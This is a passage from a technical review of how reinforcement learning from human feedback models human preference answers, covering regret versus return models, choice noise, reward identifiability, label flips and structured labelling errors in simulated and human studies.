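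The delivery study provides better evidence, and its result falls between the two models. Bootstrapped return gives the starting position no weight, regret gives it −1, and the fitted weight was −0.53. The difference matters when clips start in different places. Suppose one robot starts ten steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it, while another starts three steps away and retreats by two. If the expert knows the true distances, the bootstrapped returns are −10 and −7, so an expert who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the retreating robot because it is still closer. The regrets are 0 and 4, so an expert who judges by regret prefers the robot that made progress. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from human answers with a version of bootstrapped return that used the true values, it did no better than regret and sometimes worse.

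### What the expert thinks the agent can do

To judge a segment, even an expert who understands the world perfectly has to assume how well the agent will act in it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that regret assumes flawless behaviour after the segment ends. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from it, and the cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one.

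In an invented example, the short road scores −5 points and the long road −10, and going over the cliff subtracts another 100. An expert who expects perfect driving prefers the short road by 5 points. An expert who expects the car to go over the cliff one time in ten values the short road at −5 − 10 = −15 and prefers the long road by 5 points. With softmax choice, each expert picks the road they prefer 99% of the time, so the two almost always disagree, even though they have the same reward function and the same knowledge of the road.

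Dandekar and colleagues propose a model in which people judge actions as in the regret model, but against the policy they imagine the agent to have, which needn't be the best possible one. They argue that people would ideally imagine roughly the best policy the agent can reach through training. For example, an expert who overestimates how well a car can learn to drive will teach it to drive along a cliff, which it can't do safely.

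An experiment tested the harm from wrong expectations with a simulated expert on a seven-by-seven grid with two cliff cells. The agent acted randomly at a fixed rate, and the expert assumed either the right rate or a wrong one. When half of the agent's actions were random, it earned −7.4 on average if the expert knew this and −8.5 if the expert assumed perfect control. But when 10% were random, the agent did better with the expert who assumed perfect control than with the one who knew the rate (3.1 against 1.5). Knowing the right rate gave the best result at three of the four rates tested.

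Dandekar and colleagues then tried to change real people's expectations. They showed participants 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, a second had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen neither video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis included 46 from each group.

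People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. It's hard to be sure that beliefs about the car's ability caused the difference. Participants who saw the crash described the car's skills less favourably, but watching a crash might make anyone more cautious about driving, whatever they think of the car.

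None of the simulated experts in B-Pref models a person's opinion of the agent. If people's opinions of the agent affect their judgments, their answers could shift during training as they watch it improve, even though what they want from it stays the same.

### Changing people to fit the model

Instead of looking for a formula that describes people, researchers could try to get people to follow the formula they already have. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game in three ways:

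- They displayed each segment's return or regret next to the clip, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with practice pairs and feedback.
- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judging by return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret.

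They repeated the teaching experiment with a twist, in which people learned the method in the delivery game and then applied it in a new game about a spaceship with different scoring. Each experiment had a control group that got no such help:

| Intervention | Model it aimed at | People | Did answers move towards the model? | Better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | return | 39 | yes | yes |
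| Display | regret | 43 | yes | yes |
| Teaching, same game | return | 10 | yes | no, worse |
| Teaching, same game | regret | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teaching, new game | return | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teaching, new game | regret | 10 | no | yes |
| New question | return | 9 | yes | yes |
| New question | regret | 9 | slightly, but not significantly | yes |

The display worked well, but it requires the ground-truth reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Teaching and rewording can be used in practice. The policy results are less certain, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged them from performance curves without a statistical test. In the new game, for instance, teaching regret improved the policies but did not measurably change how well the answers fitted the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the one bad policy result to the return model's problem with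 the zero point of the reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the spaceship because people were tired from having to learn two games and a laborious calculation. The regret group did find it harder to focus than the return group, but on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7, they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the return group. They also felt less able to calculate the quantity they had learned (4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0).

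The other explanation is that there was little left to change. Even without any training in how to choose, the control group followed the regret model more closely than the return-trained group followed the return model. This supports the 2022 findings and avoids a possible confound in them. In the display experiment, everyone had seen regret figures, labelled "opportunity cost", while learning the game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe that teaching procedure as the one from 2022. If the 2022 participants also saw such figures, the figures may have biased them towards regret. The controls in the spaceship experiment had seen only a running score, which is the return, and they still leaned towards regret.

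People also seemed to find regret more reasonable. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for return. These averages are rough because each group had ten people, but the spaceship groups gave similar ratings of 6.6 and 4.8.

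A final experiment added tunnels that move the van to a random place, so that good decisions could turn out badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to judge a path by its outcome, including luck. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model. The wording of a question can therefore change how people choose in ways its designers don't expect, and a preference model that fits answers to one question may not fit answers to another.

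## Is choice noise a nuisance or a source of information?

Most preference models use the same softmax formula to turn an expert's judgement into an answer, whether the expert judges by return or by regret. The errors this formula adds are informative because a softmax expert errs more often on close pairs than on clear ones. A learner can therefore use the expert's error rate on a pair to estimate how far apart the two segments are, which it couldn't do from a correct answer alone.

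### What correct answers leave out

Suppose a delivery robot can lose a parcel, leave it with a neighbour or bring it to the right door. One customer values these outcomes at 0, 6 and 10 points, and another values them at 0, 4 and 10. For both customers, an error-free expert chooses the door over the neighbour and the neighbour over a lost parcel, so further comparisons between the three outcomes won't distinguish the customers.

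The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can either leave the parcel with the neighbour or take a risky route that is equally likely to reach the door or lose the parcel. The risky route is worth 5 points on average to both customers, so the robot should take it for a customer who values leaving the parcel with the neighbour at 4, but not for one who values that at 6. The robot can't tell which to do from correct answers alone, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes and not the gaps between them.

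A softmax expert reveals the gaps through its mistakes. With β = 1, it gets this many answers wrong:

| Comparison | Neighbour worth 6 | Neighbour worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour against lost parcel | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| Door against neighbour | 1.8% | 0.25% |

If $e$ is the error rate for a pair, the gap in reward is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The logarithm is called the log odds of a correct answer. An error rate of 1.8% gives a gap of 4, and 0.25% gives a gap of 6. A learner that doesn't know β gets both gaps wrong by the same factor. It can still work out that the reward for leaving the parcel with the neighbour is 60% of the way from the reward for losing it to the reward for delivering it to the door, which is enough to choose the route.

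Measuring rare errors takes many answers. In 1,000 comparisons between the neighbour and a lost parcel, the expert would make two or three mistakes for one customer and about 18 for the other. If the gap were 20 points, the expert would make one mistake in nearly 500 million answers. A learner can therefore use noise to measure only fairly small gaps, although it can add several of them together when other outcomes fall between the two it wants to compare.

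Error-free answers can reveal gaps too, if a segment contains several outcomes. Suppose each segment shows two deliveries. Two parcels left with the neighbour are worth 12 points to one customer and 8 to the other, while one parcel at the door and one lost parcel are worth 10 to both. The mixed segment replaces the coin toss, so an error-free expert prefers the neighbour segment for the first customer and the mixed segment for the second. This is probably one reason error-free experts can teach a simulated walker, whose 50-step segments mix good and bad steps in many proportions.

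Correct answers are more misleading when a learner only counts which policy wins more comparisons. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 3 points, while a bold one earns 10 points 40% of the time and otherwise nothing. The bold policy is better on average, at 4 points, but an error-free expert who sees one run of each prefers the cautious policy 60% of the time. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a study of learning when the choice formula is unknown, gives a similar example. Softmax choice doesn't always fix the problem. With β = 1, the expert still prefers the cautious policy 57% of the time. A learner has to recover the rewards from the error rates and then average them.

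Trade-offs can require knowing how much better one option is than another even when no chance is involved. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two people who agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree on which prompts matter most. If a language model can't give the best response to every prompt, the two people may want different models, and comparisons of responses to the same prompt can't show this difference. The paper therefore argues for feedback that also records how much better one response is.

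### What unlimited answers determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could find out about the reward if it had unlimited answers:

| What the expert compares | How it answers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All possible segments | softmax | rewards for steps that can't happen |
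| Whole episodes | softmax | shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
| All possible segments | error-free | at least the scale; in some environments, everything about possible steps except the order of their rewards and which are positive, zero or negative |
| Gambles over whole episodes | error-free | shaping, the scale, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |

Shaping means adding a bonus when the agent enters a state and taking it back when the agent leaves. With discounting, the altered reward is

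$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the bonus attached to state $s$. The bonuses cancel out along an episode, apart from the one for the starting state. If every possible starting state has the same bonus, all episodes change by the same amount, so no comparison between them can detect the change. Shaping never changes which policy is best, so this gap in the learner's knowledge is harmless.

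The last row shows a way to learn about gaps without relying on the expert's errors. The expert tells the robot directly whether the neighbour is better than an even chance of the door or a lost parcel. This requires the expert to compare probabilities of outcomes, which a pair of video clips doesn't show.

An expert that makes mistakes can teach the learner more than one that doesn't, because comparisons of segments with softmax noise leave less of the reward function undetermined than error-free comparisons do. But this relies on the strong assumptions that the learner knows the noise formula exactly and sees every pair often enough to measure its error rate. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise don't reveal how much better one segment is than another.

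Their result for segments also allows comparisons between segments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty segment. The log odds that the expert prefers the step are β times the step's reward, which fixes the zero point of the reward scale. When all segments are equally long, the zero point stays unknown even with softmax noise, which is why the delivery van in the experiments by Knox and colleagues could learn to drive forever.

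Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if the reward that best fits unlimited answers always has the same best policies as the reward that produced them, even if the two rewards differ. They assume that the answers cover every pair of segments of a given length and that the learner uses the same model as the expert. They prove that the model is not identifiable when the expert compares returns without error. Their counterexample is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better, but the expert would still rank the three outcomes the same way.

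Another of their proofs involves no chance. In a version with round numbers, an agent can leave a room directly for a penalty of 10, or go through a side room in two steps, each with a penalty of $x$. The detour is better if $x$ is 4, for a total of 8, but worse if $x$ is 6, for a total of 12. An error-free expert who compares single steps reports only that a penalty of $x$ is better than a penalty of 10, which is true in both cases. Comparing two-step segments would solve this case, but Knox and colleagues show that for any fixed segment length, a long enough detour causes the same problem.

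The regret model passes the test with or without noise. Segments without a bad decision rank above all others, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best in each state. For example, an error-free expert who judges by regret prefers the gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, even if the gamble loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the gamble wins.

Answers based on regret have their own weakness when the environment changes. The regret of the earlier lottery ticket shows that buying it loses 0.9 points on average, but not that the prize is 100 points. If the odds improved from one in a thousand to one in ten, buying a ticket would gain 9 points on average, but a learner that had attached a fixed reward of −0.9 to the purchase would still count it as a loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem affects any data that depend on the reward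 only through the average value of actions. Softmax comparisons based on return would reveal the prize itself if the learner saw some winning tickets.

### Flips hide the size of a gap

Random flips are as common on clear pairs as on close ones, so they carry no information about the gap. As described earlier, flips at rate ε turn a probability $p$ of choosing the better segment into

$$q = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

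At ε = 0.1, the expert never chooses the better segment more than 90% of the time. A learner that expects pure softmax noise interprets 90% as a gap of about 2.2, however large the gap really is:

| True gap | Better segment chosen | Gap read by a learner that ignores flips | Gap read by a learner that assumes 5% flips | Gap read by a learner that knows the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1 |
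| 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 2.14 | 2.73 | 5 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 10 |

The learner that ignores flips can't find a reward that fits all these readings. Suppose A leads B by 5 points and B leads C by 5, so that A leads C by 10. The learner estimates these gaps as 2.14, 2.14 and 2.20. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 4.28. With equally many answers for each pair, the best fit is about 1.6 for each short gap and 3.2 for the long one. More answers make the learner more certain of these estimates without correcting them.

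The compromise keeps the segments in the right order, but it can still lead to a wrong decision. For the customer who values the three delivery outcomes at 0, 6 and 10, the same calculation puts the neighbour at 5.1 instead of 6. If the risky route reached the door 55% of the time, it would be worth 5.5, so the robot would take it even though the customer would prefer the neighbour.

Ignoring flips does harm when it shrinks some gaps more than others, as with the parcel. It is less harmful when gaps are small. A flip rate of 10% shrinks all very small gaps by about 20%, and shrinking every gap by the same factor doesn't change which behaviour is best. Large gaps can also shrink evenly under special conditions, such as when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the differences between segments follow a normal distribution.

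A learner that knows the flip rate can undo the distortion by calculating

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and then converting $p$ into a gap as before. In practice this works much better for small gaps than for large ones. Gaps of 5 and 10 produce correct answers 89.5% and 90.0% of the time, so it would take about 13,000 answers to the same pair to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Without flips, 1,000 answers would do, since the expert would make about seven mistakes at a gap of 5 and almost certainly none at a gap of 10.

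The assumed flip rate must also be accurate. With an assumed rate of 9% instead of the true 10%, the learner would estimate a gap of 5 as 4.0. With an assumed rate of 11%, the highest possible share of correct answers would be 89%, so no gap could account for the 89.5% observed at a gap of 5. For a gap of 1, either error would shift the estimate by only 0.03.

A researcher can estimate the flip rate from the answers because softmax errors disappear as the reward gap between the trajectories grows, but flips don't. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits a reward function on four fifths of the comparisons and estimates the flip rate on the rest. Using the same comparisons for both makes the estimate too low, presumably because a flexible reward function partly fits the flipped answers. The study checks the method by reversing a known share of the answers,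 up to 20%. The flip rate can be identified only if it is below one half, since flipping 80% of the answers to one reward looks the same as flipping 20% of the answers to the opposite reward.

It's much harder to find out which answers are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a learner that already knows the true reward and has to decide from a single answer whether someone reversed it. If reversals are as likely as not, even the best possible rule is wrong with probability

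$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|\text{gap}|}}$$

which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. To find every flipped answer in a collection of $n$, the gaps must be about as large as the logarithm of $n$, or 9.2 for 10,000 answers. Filters for wrong answers therefore can't be reliable on close pairs, however good their reward network is.

Some learners need only the order, and for them every kind of error is a nuisance. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) points out that an expert becomes nearly exact if the learner repeats a question and takes the majority answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. The majority vote discards the size of the majority, which would have revealed the gap in reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also averages out noise, scoring each response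 by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Its aim is to find responses with a high reward, and its main theoretical result has the same form with or without softmax noise.

In B-Pref, softmax errors mostly harmed learning. The learner's formula exactly matched how the Stoc expert chose, and with unlimited data that expert's answers would reveal at least as much as the Oracle's. But the algorithms had at most a few thousand answers for the walking tasks and rarely saw the same pair twice. They had to infer error rates from different pairs that looked similar, and with so few answers, a wrong answer mostly misleads the learner.

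### Close, or just hard to judge?

Reading gaps from error rates requires the same β for every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, questions this on the grounds that people sometimes split evenly because they don't notice an important difference. A chatbot's answer might be fluent but contain a subtle error that makes it much worse than its rival. If few readers spot the error, a softmax learner concludes that the two answers are about equally good. Xing distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden", and models both with

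$$\text{log odds} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in reward that careful thought would reveal, β is the attention people pay to it, and η is a habit such as preferring the longer answer. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair.

When attention and habits can vary this freely, the choices alone determine nothing about the reward, because for any reward, some combination of the two produces exactly the observed choices. Even without such habits, uneven attention can mislead the learner. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B 1 and C 0. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the usual softmax fit ranks B above A because B beats C much more often than A does.

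Xing proposes a test for this. If a single reward explains the answers, the log odds must add up to zero around any cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, also fail the test by more than chance can explain. Xing sees this as a sign of limited attention, but flips could contribute. The log odds for the flipped answers about A, B and C in the previous section add up to 2.14 + 2.14 − 2.20 = 2.08, so the test can show that the softmax model is wrong, but not why.

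Another kind of question can help separate noise from reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) estimates an average reward and a noise level for every response. Comparisons alone can't determine their shared scale, because doubling every reward and noise level doesn't change the answers. The paper adds labels for whether a single response meets each of two fixed standards, and proves that these determine both quantities. The proof assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, so it depends on a noise formula too.

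### When the simulator and the learner share a formula

In many simulations, the expert chooses between trajectories using the same formula that the learner assumes. If the learner recovers the reward, this shows that the fitting procedure works and that the questions and the number of answers were sufficient. It doesn't show that the formula describes how people choose, because the researchers used the formula to produce the data.

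An early case dates from 2012. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, wanted to learn a policy from comparisons of short trajectories that start in the same state. Their simulated expert knows a good policy and prefers the trajectory that is closer to what this policy would have done. Closeness is the sum of the distances between states and between actions at each step. The expert sometimes errs, with a probability of choosing trajectory A of

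$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(B) - d(A)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the average distance from the good policy's trajectories and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose curve is much like softmax. The learner looks for the hidden policy using the same distance and the same formula.

The method found good policies in all four tasks, which included balancing a bicycle and swinging a two-part robot into a handstand. Wilson and colleagues also showed that, in a task where a car has to get out of a valley, 50 selected questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. These results are useful for inference and for choosing questions, but they don't show that people judge behaviour by its distance from a policy they have in mind. A person might be just as happy with a car that climbs out by a different route, while the simulated expert would rate it lower for being different.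 Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that the feedback in these experiments came from the learner's own model, and that it wasn't clear whether the method would work with real people.

An error-free expert makes a test less circular in one respect, because the usual learner assumes softmax errors and this expert makes none. (A learner can also drop that assumption, as in the linear program for error-free answers that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe in their study of reward specification.) But the expert still compares segments by their summed rewards, and the learner still assumes that it does. Flipping some of the expert's answers doesn't change this shared assumption, so none of these tests can show what happens if people don't add up rewards.

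In a deliberately circular test on 100 random maps of their delivery game, Knox and colleagues had the return model and the regret model each learn from answers that the same model had generated. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every number of answers, with and without noise. They describe this as evidence about which model they would want people to follow if they could choose, not about which one people do follow.

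### Wrong and right models of an irrational expert

A few studies have deliberately given the learner a wrong model of the expert and measured how much worse it learned. The three main ones used demonstrations instead of comparisons, so the learner inferred the reward from how the expert performed the task. Their numerical results don't apply to comparisons, but some of their reasoning does.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a learner could discover an expert's biases from data. They simulated 12 experts who moved around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some experts gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of them also had softmax noise. A neural network learned how the expert plans, and the researchers measured how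 much of the possible reward an agent collected after learning from each expert:

| Learner | Average over 12 experts | Optimal expert | Optimal expert with softmax noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes softmax noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
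| Exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned poorly, which lowered its score by about 11 percentage points with the optimal expert. Without noise, the exact planner scored 96% or more with four of the five biased experts, even though it didn't account for their biases. Its poor results came mainly from noise that it didn't account for either.

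This mostly supports using softmax learners for comparisons. A learner that treats every answer as correct can't account for mistakes, so a single wrong answer can eliminate the true reward. The commonly used comparison learner at least allows for some errors.

Any behaviour is consistent with any reward if the expert can plan in any way. Shah and colleagues therefore had to assume that experts plan the same way in similar tasks, and either that experts are close to optimal or that their goals are known in some tasks. Learning from comparisons also requires some outside knowledge of the expert, as Xing's result about attention and habits shows.

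Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational expert can teach more than a rational one if the learner knows exactly how the expert is irrational. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic and may care more or less about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same whatever the preference, so the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about it. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead drives worse but reveals more about the preference, because they leave the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them and otherwise merge normally.

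They also prove that softmax choice can reveal everything about the reward in cases where rational choice reveals nothing. The proof uses a single choice between two actions, so the same reasoning applies directly to comparisons. If one action is always better, a rational expert always takes it, however much better it is, while a softmax expert takes it more often when the difference in reward is larger. This is how the error-prone expert in the parcel example revealed the value of the neighbour.

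The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax noise for experts with systematic biases, the learner could end up further from the true reward than if it had ignored the demonstrations. However, knowing the right kind of bias often helped a lot, even when the learner got its strength wrong. For comparisons, the obvious bias to model is that of the short-sighted expert in B-Pref, who gives more weight to the end of a segment. Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a learner could include such weights in its formula or infer them from the answers. With roughly the right weights, the learner would be less likely to overestimate how much a stumble at the end of a walker segment reduces the reward. Chan and colleagues' results make this approach promising, but they didn't test it on comparisons.

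*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one reassuring result about how errors in the model of the expert affect the learned reward. The discouraging result is that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward. The proof uses an expert who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the data and nowhere else, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

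The reassuring answer is a limit on the average squared error in the reward's parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $D$ measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour, and $c$ measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving $D therefore halves the worst possible average error. The theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the parameters. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never reverse that preference.

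Simulated experts who were short-sighted or misjudged the physics behaved as the theorem predicts. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which they tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the learner's model was to this human behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred reward, and there was no sign of a small modelling error causing a large reward error. But the "human" in this analysis was a program that imitated the ten players, and the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

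A version of the reassuring result should hold for softmax comparisons, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gaps are limited, and the pairs differ in every feature. It doesn't cover random flips. With random flips, the probability of a wrong answer stops falling at ε, however large the gap, and this breaks the concavity condition. That is why assuming a flip rate of 9% instead of 10% turned a gap of 5 into a gap of 4, even though it hardly changes the predicted answers.

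## Are human departures from the written reward random mistakes?

A person's answer can contradict the ground-truth reward for several reasons. Recall the walker segments: in A, worth 21 points, the walker strides along well and then stumbles, while in B and C, worth 20 and 16, it keeps a steady pace. Someone who picks C over A may have done one of three things:

- They slipped. They meant to pick A and pressed the wrong button, which could have happened with any pair.
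- They misjudged the pair. Such errors should be rare for A and C, which are 5 points apart, and common for A and B.
- They wanted something else. A person who thinks that a robot has failed if it stumbles will pick C every time, and by their own standard they are right.

Slips average out over many answers, but departures persist when the person has a different goal from the written reward. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in Atari games, but they never defined a mistake, so we can't tell from those rates which kind of departure is common.

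### Errors that depend on the segments

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das simulate experts whose errors fall on particular pairs. They define eight variants:

- Similarity errors fall on segments that resemble each other. One variant compares the raw recordings, and another compares short summaries of them from a neural network.
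- Magnitude errors depend on how much two segments differ in the torques at the joints, on the theory that large torques make a robot look unstable.
- Margin errors fall on pairs to which the learner's current reward function gives nearly equal returns.
- Three hybrids combine margin errors with magnitude errors or with either kind of similarity error.
- Adversarial errors fall where the wrong answer looks most plausible to the learner, in order to get past RIME's filter.

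Li and colleagues tested RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with 10% to 40% of the answers wrong, running each setting five times. RIME got lower returns with these errors than with the same number of random flips in 65 of 96 comparisons, including 30 of 32 on Cheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped. On Walker, random flips were usually worse. On three robot-arm tasks, RIME got lower returns with these errors in 49 of 60 comparisons. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

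The way RIME's filter works explains part of this. If the learned reward gives two segments the same score, a wrong answer has a predicted probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. The filter would keep that answer because its loss is below the threshold, which settled at 0.97 in the walker experiments of Cheng and colleagues. But a wrong answer about two similar segments often does little harm, since their true returns tend to be similar too. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the robot.

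PEBBLE has no filter, so it shows whether RIME's still helps. With 30% of the answers wrong, the average returns were as follows, with RIME first and PEBBLE second:

| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (random flips) | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
| Similar segments (raw recordings) | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| Torque differences | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
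| Near-ties in the learned reward | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
| Similar segments and near-ties | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings, because in their comparison of four algorithms RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But four equally good algorithms would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah figure is worse than that. Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher average in 54 of the 84 settings with structured errors and in 8 of the 12 with random flips, which is nearly the same proportion. So a filter built for random flips still helps on Quadruped but can seriously hurt performance on Cheetah.

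These experts are also harsher than a person who finds some pairs hard. Someone who can't tell two clips apart will guess, and half the guesses will be right. The margin expert is always wrong about the pairs it misjudges, and it picks them by looking at the learner's reward function, which no human expert can see. For the torque hybrid, the researchers chose the weighting separately for each robot and error rate after trying several. (The formula they print for magnitude errors gives a flip probability of $N$ for a pair in one order and $1-N$ in the other. That averages 50%, so the runs at 10% to 40% must have used some other rule.)

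If the learner knows what kind of pair the expert gets wrong, it can learn better by discarding answers about such pairs. Li and colleagues tested this on the walker with similarity errors by leaving out the answers about the most similar segments. Dropping exactly the share that was wrong consistently beat plain RIME. Dropping half of all answers, without knowing the error rate, helped when 30% or 40% were wrong. With a human expert, someone would first have to find out which pairs people get wrong.

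The study's only unprogrammed errors came from vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL compared images from two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm. On the pole task, the smallest model contradicted the ground-truth reward in 46% of its answers, mostly when the pole angles were similar. The agent trained on these answers still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the errors were random flips at the same rate. So the error rate alone is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

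The larger models made fewer errors on the pole task (7% and 1%), but their errors did slightly more harm than random flips at the same rates. Each of these results comes from a single run. On the ball task, error rates were between 30% and 46%, and no agent learned to score with either kind of error. In one image, the model misclassified a ball already in the goal as out of view. Li and colleagues think people make similar errors, but they tested no people and leave that to future user studies.

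### A robot hand and a majority of wrong answers

Human answers about another task contradict the reward so often that random error may not explain the disagreement. In this task, a simulated robot hand with 24 controllable joints has to turn a pen to a target orientation. The pen-human dataset contains human demonstrations, and the pen-cloned dataset contains the behaviour of a policy trained to imitate. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared existing human answers about these recordings with the ground-truth reward. The answers contradicted it 60% of the time for pen-human and 55% of the time for pen-cloned.

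Yang and colleagues call these answers exceptionally noisy, but the usual kinds of noise can't produce an expected error rate above 50% on any pair. A softmax expert errs most often on tied pairs, where it chooses at random, and flipping its answers at a rate below 50% moves the error rate closer to 50% but never past it. The expected average therefore can't exceed 50% either, whichever pairs the learner asks about.

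So a true rate of 60% requires some pairs on which people usually prefer the segment with the lower return. The obvious explanation is that they judge by something other than the return, like the short-sighted expert in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. People could also share a false impression of what happened in the clip, as the model had when it overlooked the ball.

However, the true rate of contradiction may not be above one half. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which used the same datasets, reports that each has only 100 human answers. If people contradicted the reward exactly half the time, 100 answers would include 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time and 55 or more about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 50% to 69% for pen-human and from 45% to 64% for pen-cloned. The pooled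 result of 115 contradictions in 200 answers is suggestive but not conclusive, since at least that many would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Random mistakes could explain a rate just under 50%. Recordings of people demonstrating the same task may all be about equally good, and a softmax expert chooses almost at random between recordings with nearly equal rewards.

The result also depends on how ties were counted. Respondents could call a pair equal, and Yang and colleagues don't specify how they counted such answers. Suppose 30 of the 100 answers were ties, all counted as contradictions, and 30 of the other 70 picked the segment with the lower return. The total would be 60%, but the error rate among actual choices would be 43%. Reversed labels could also turn 40% into 60%, since Yang and colleagues use 1 for a preference for the first segment, while the paper that released the answers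 uses 1 for the second. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would be easy to check.

A low rate of random mistakes can't explain the counts, unless ties account for most of the contradictions. At a 10% error rate, like the Mistake expert's, 55 contradictions in 100 answers would practically never occur.

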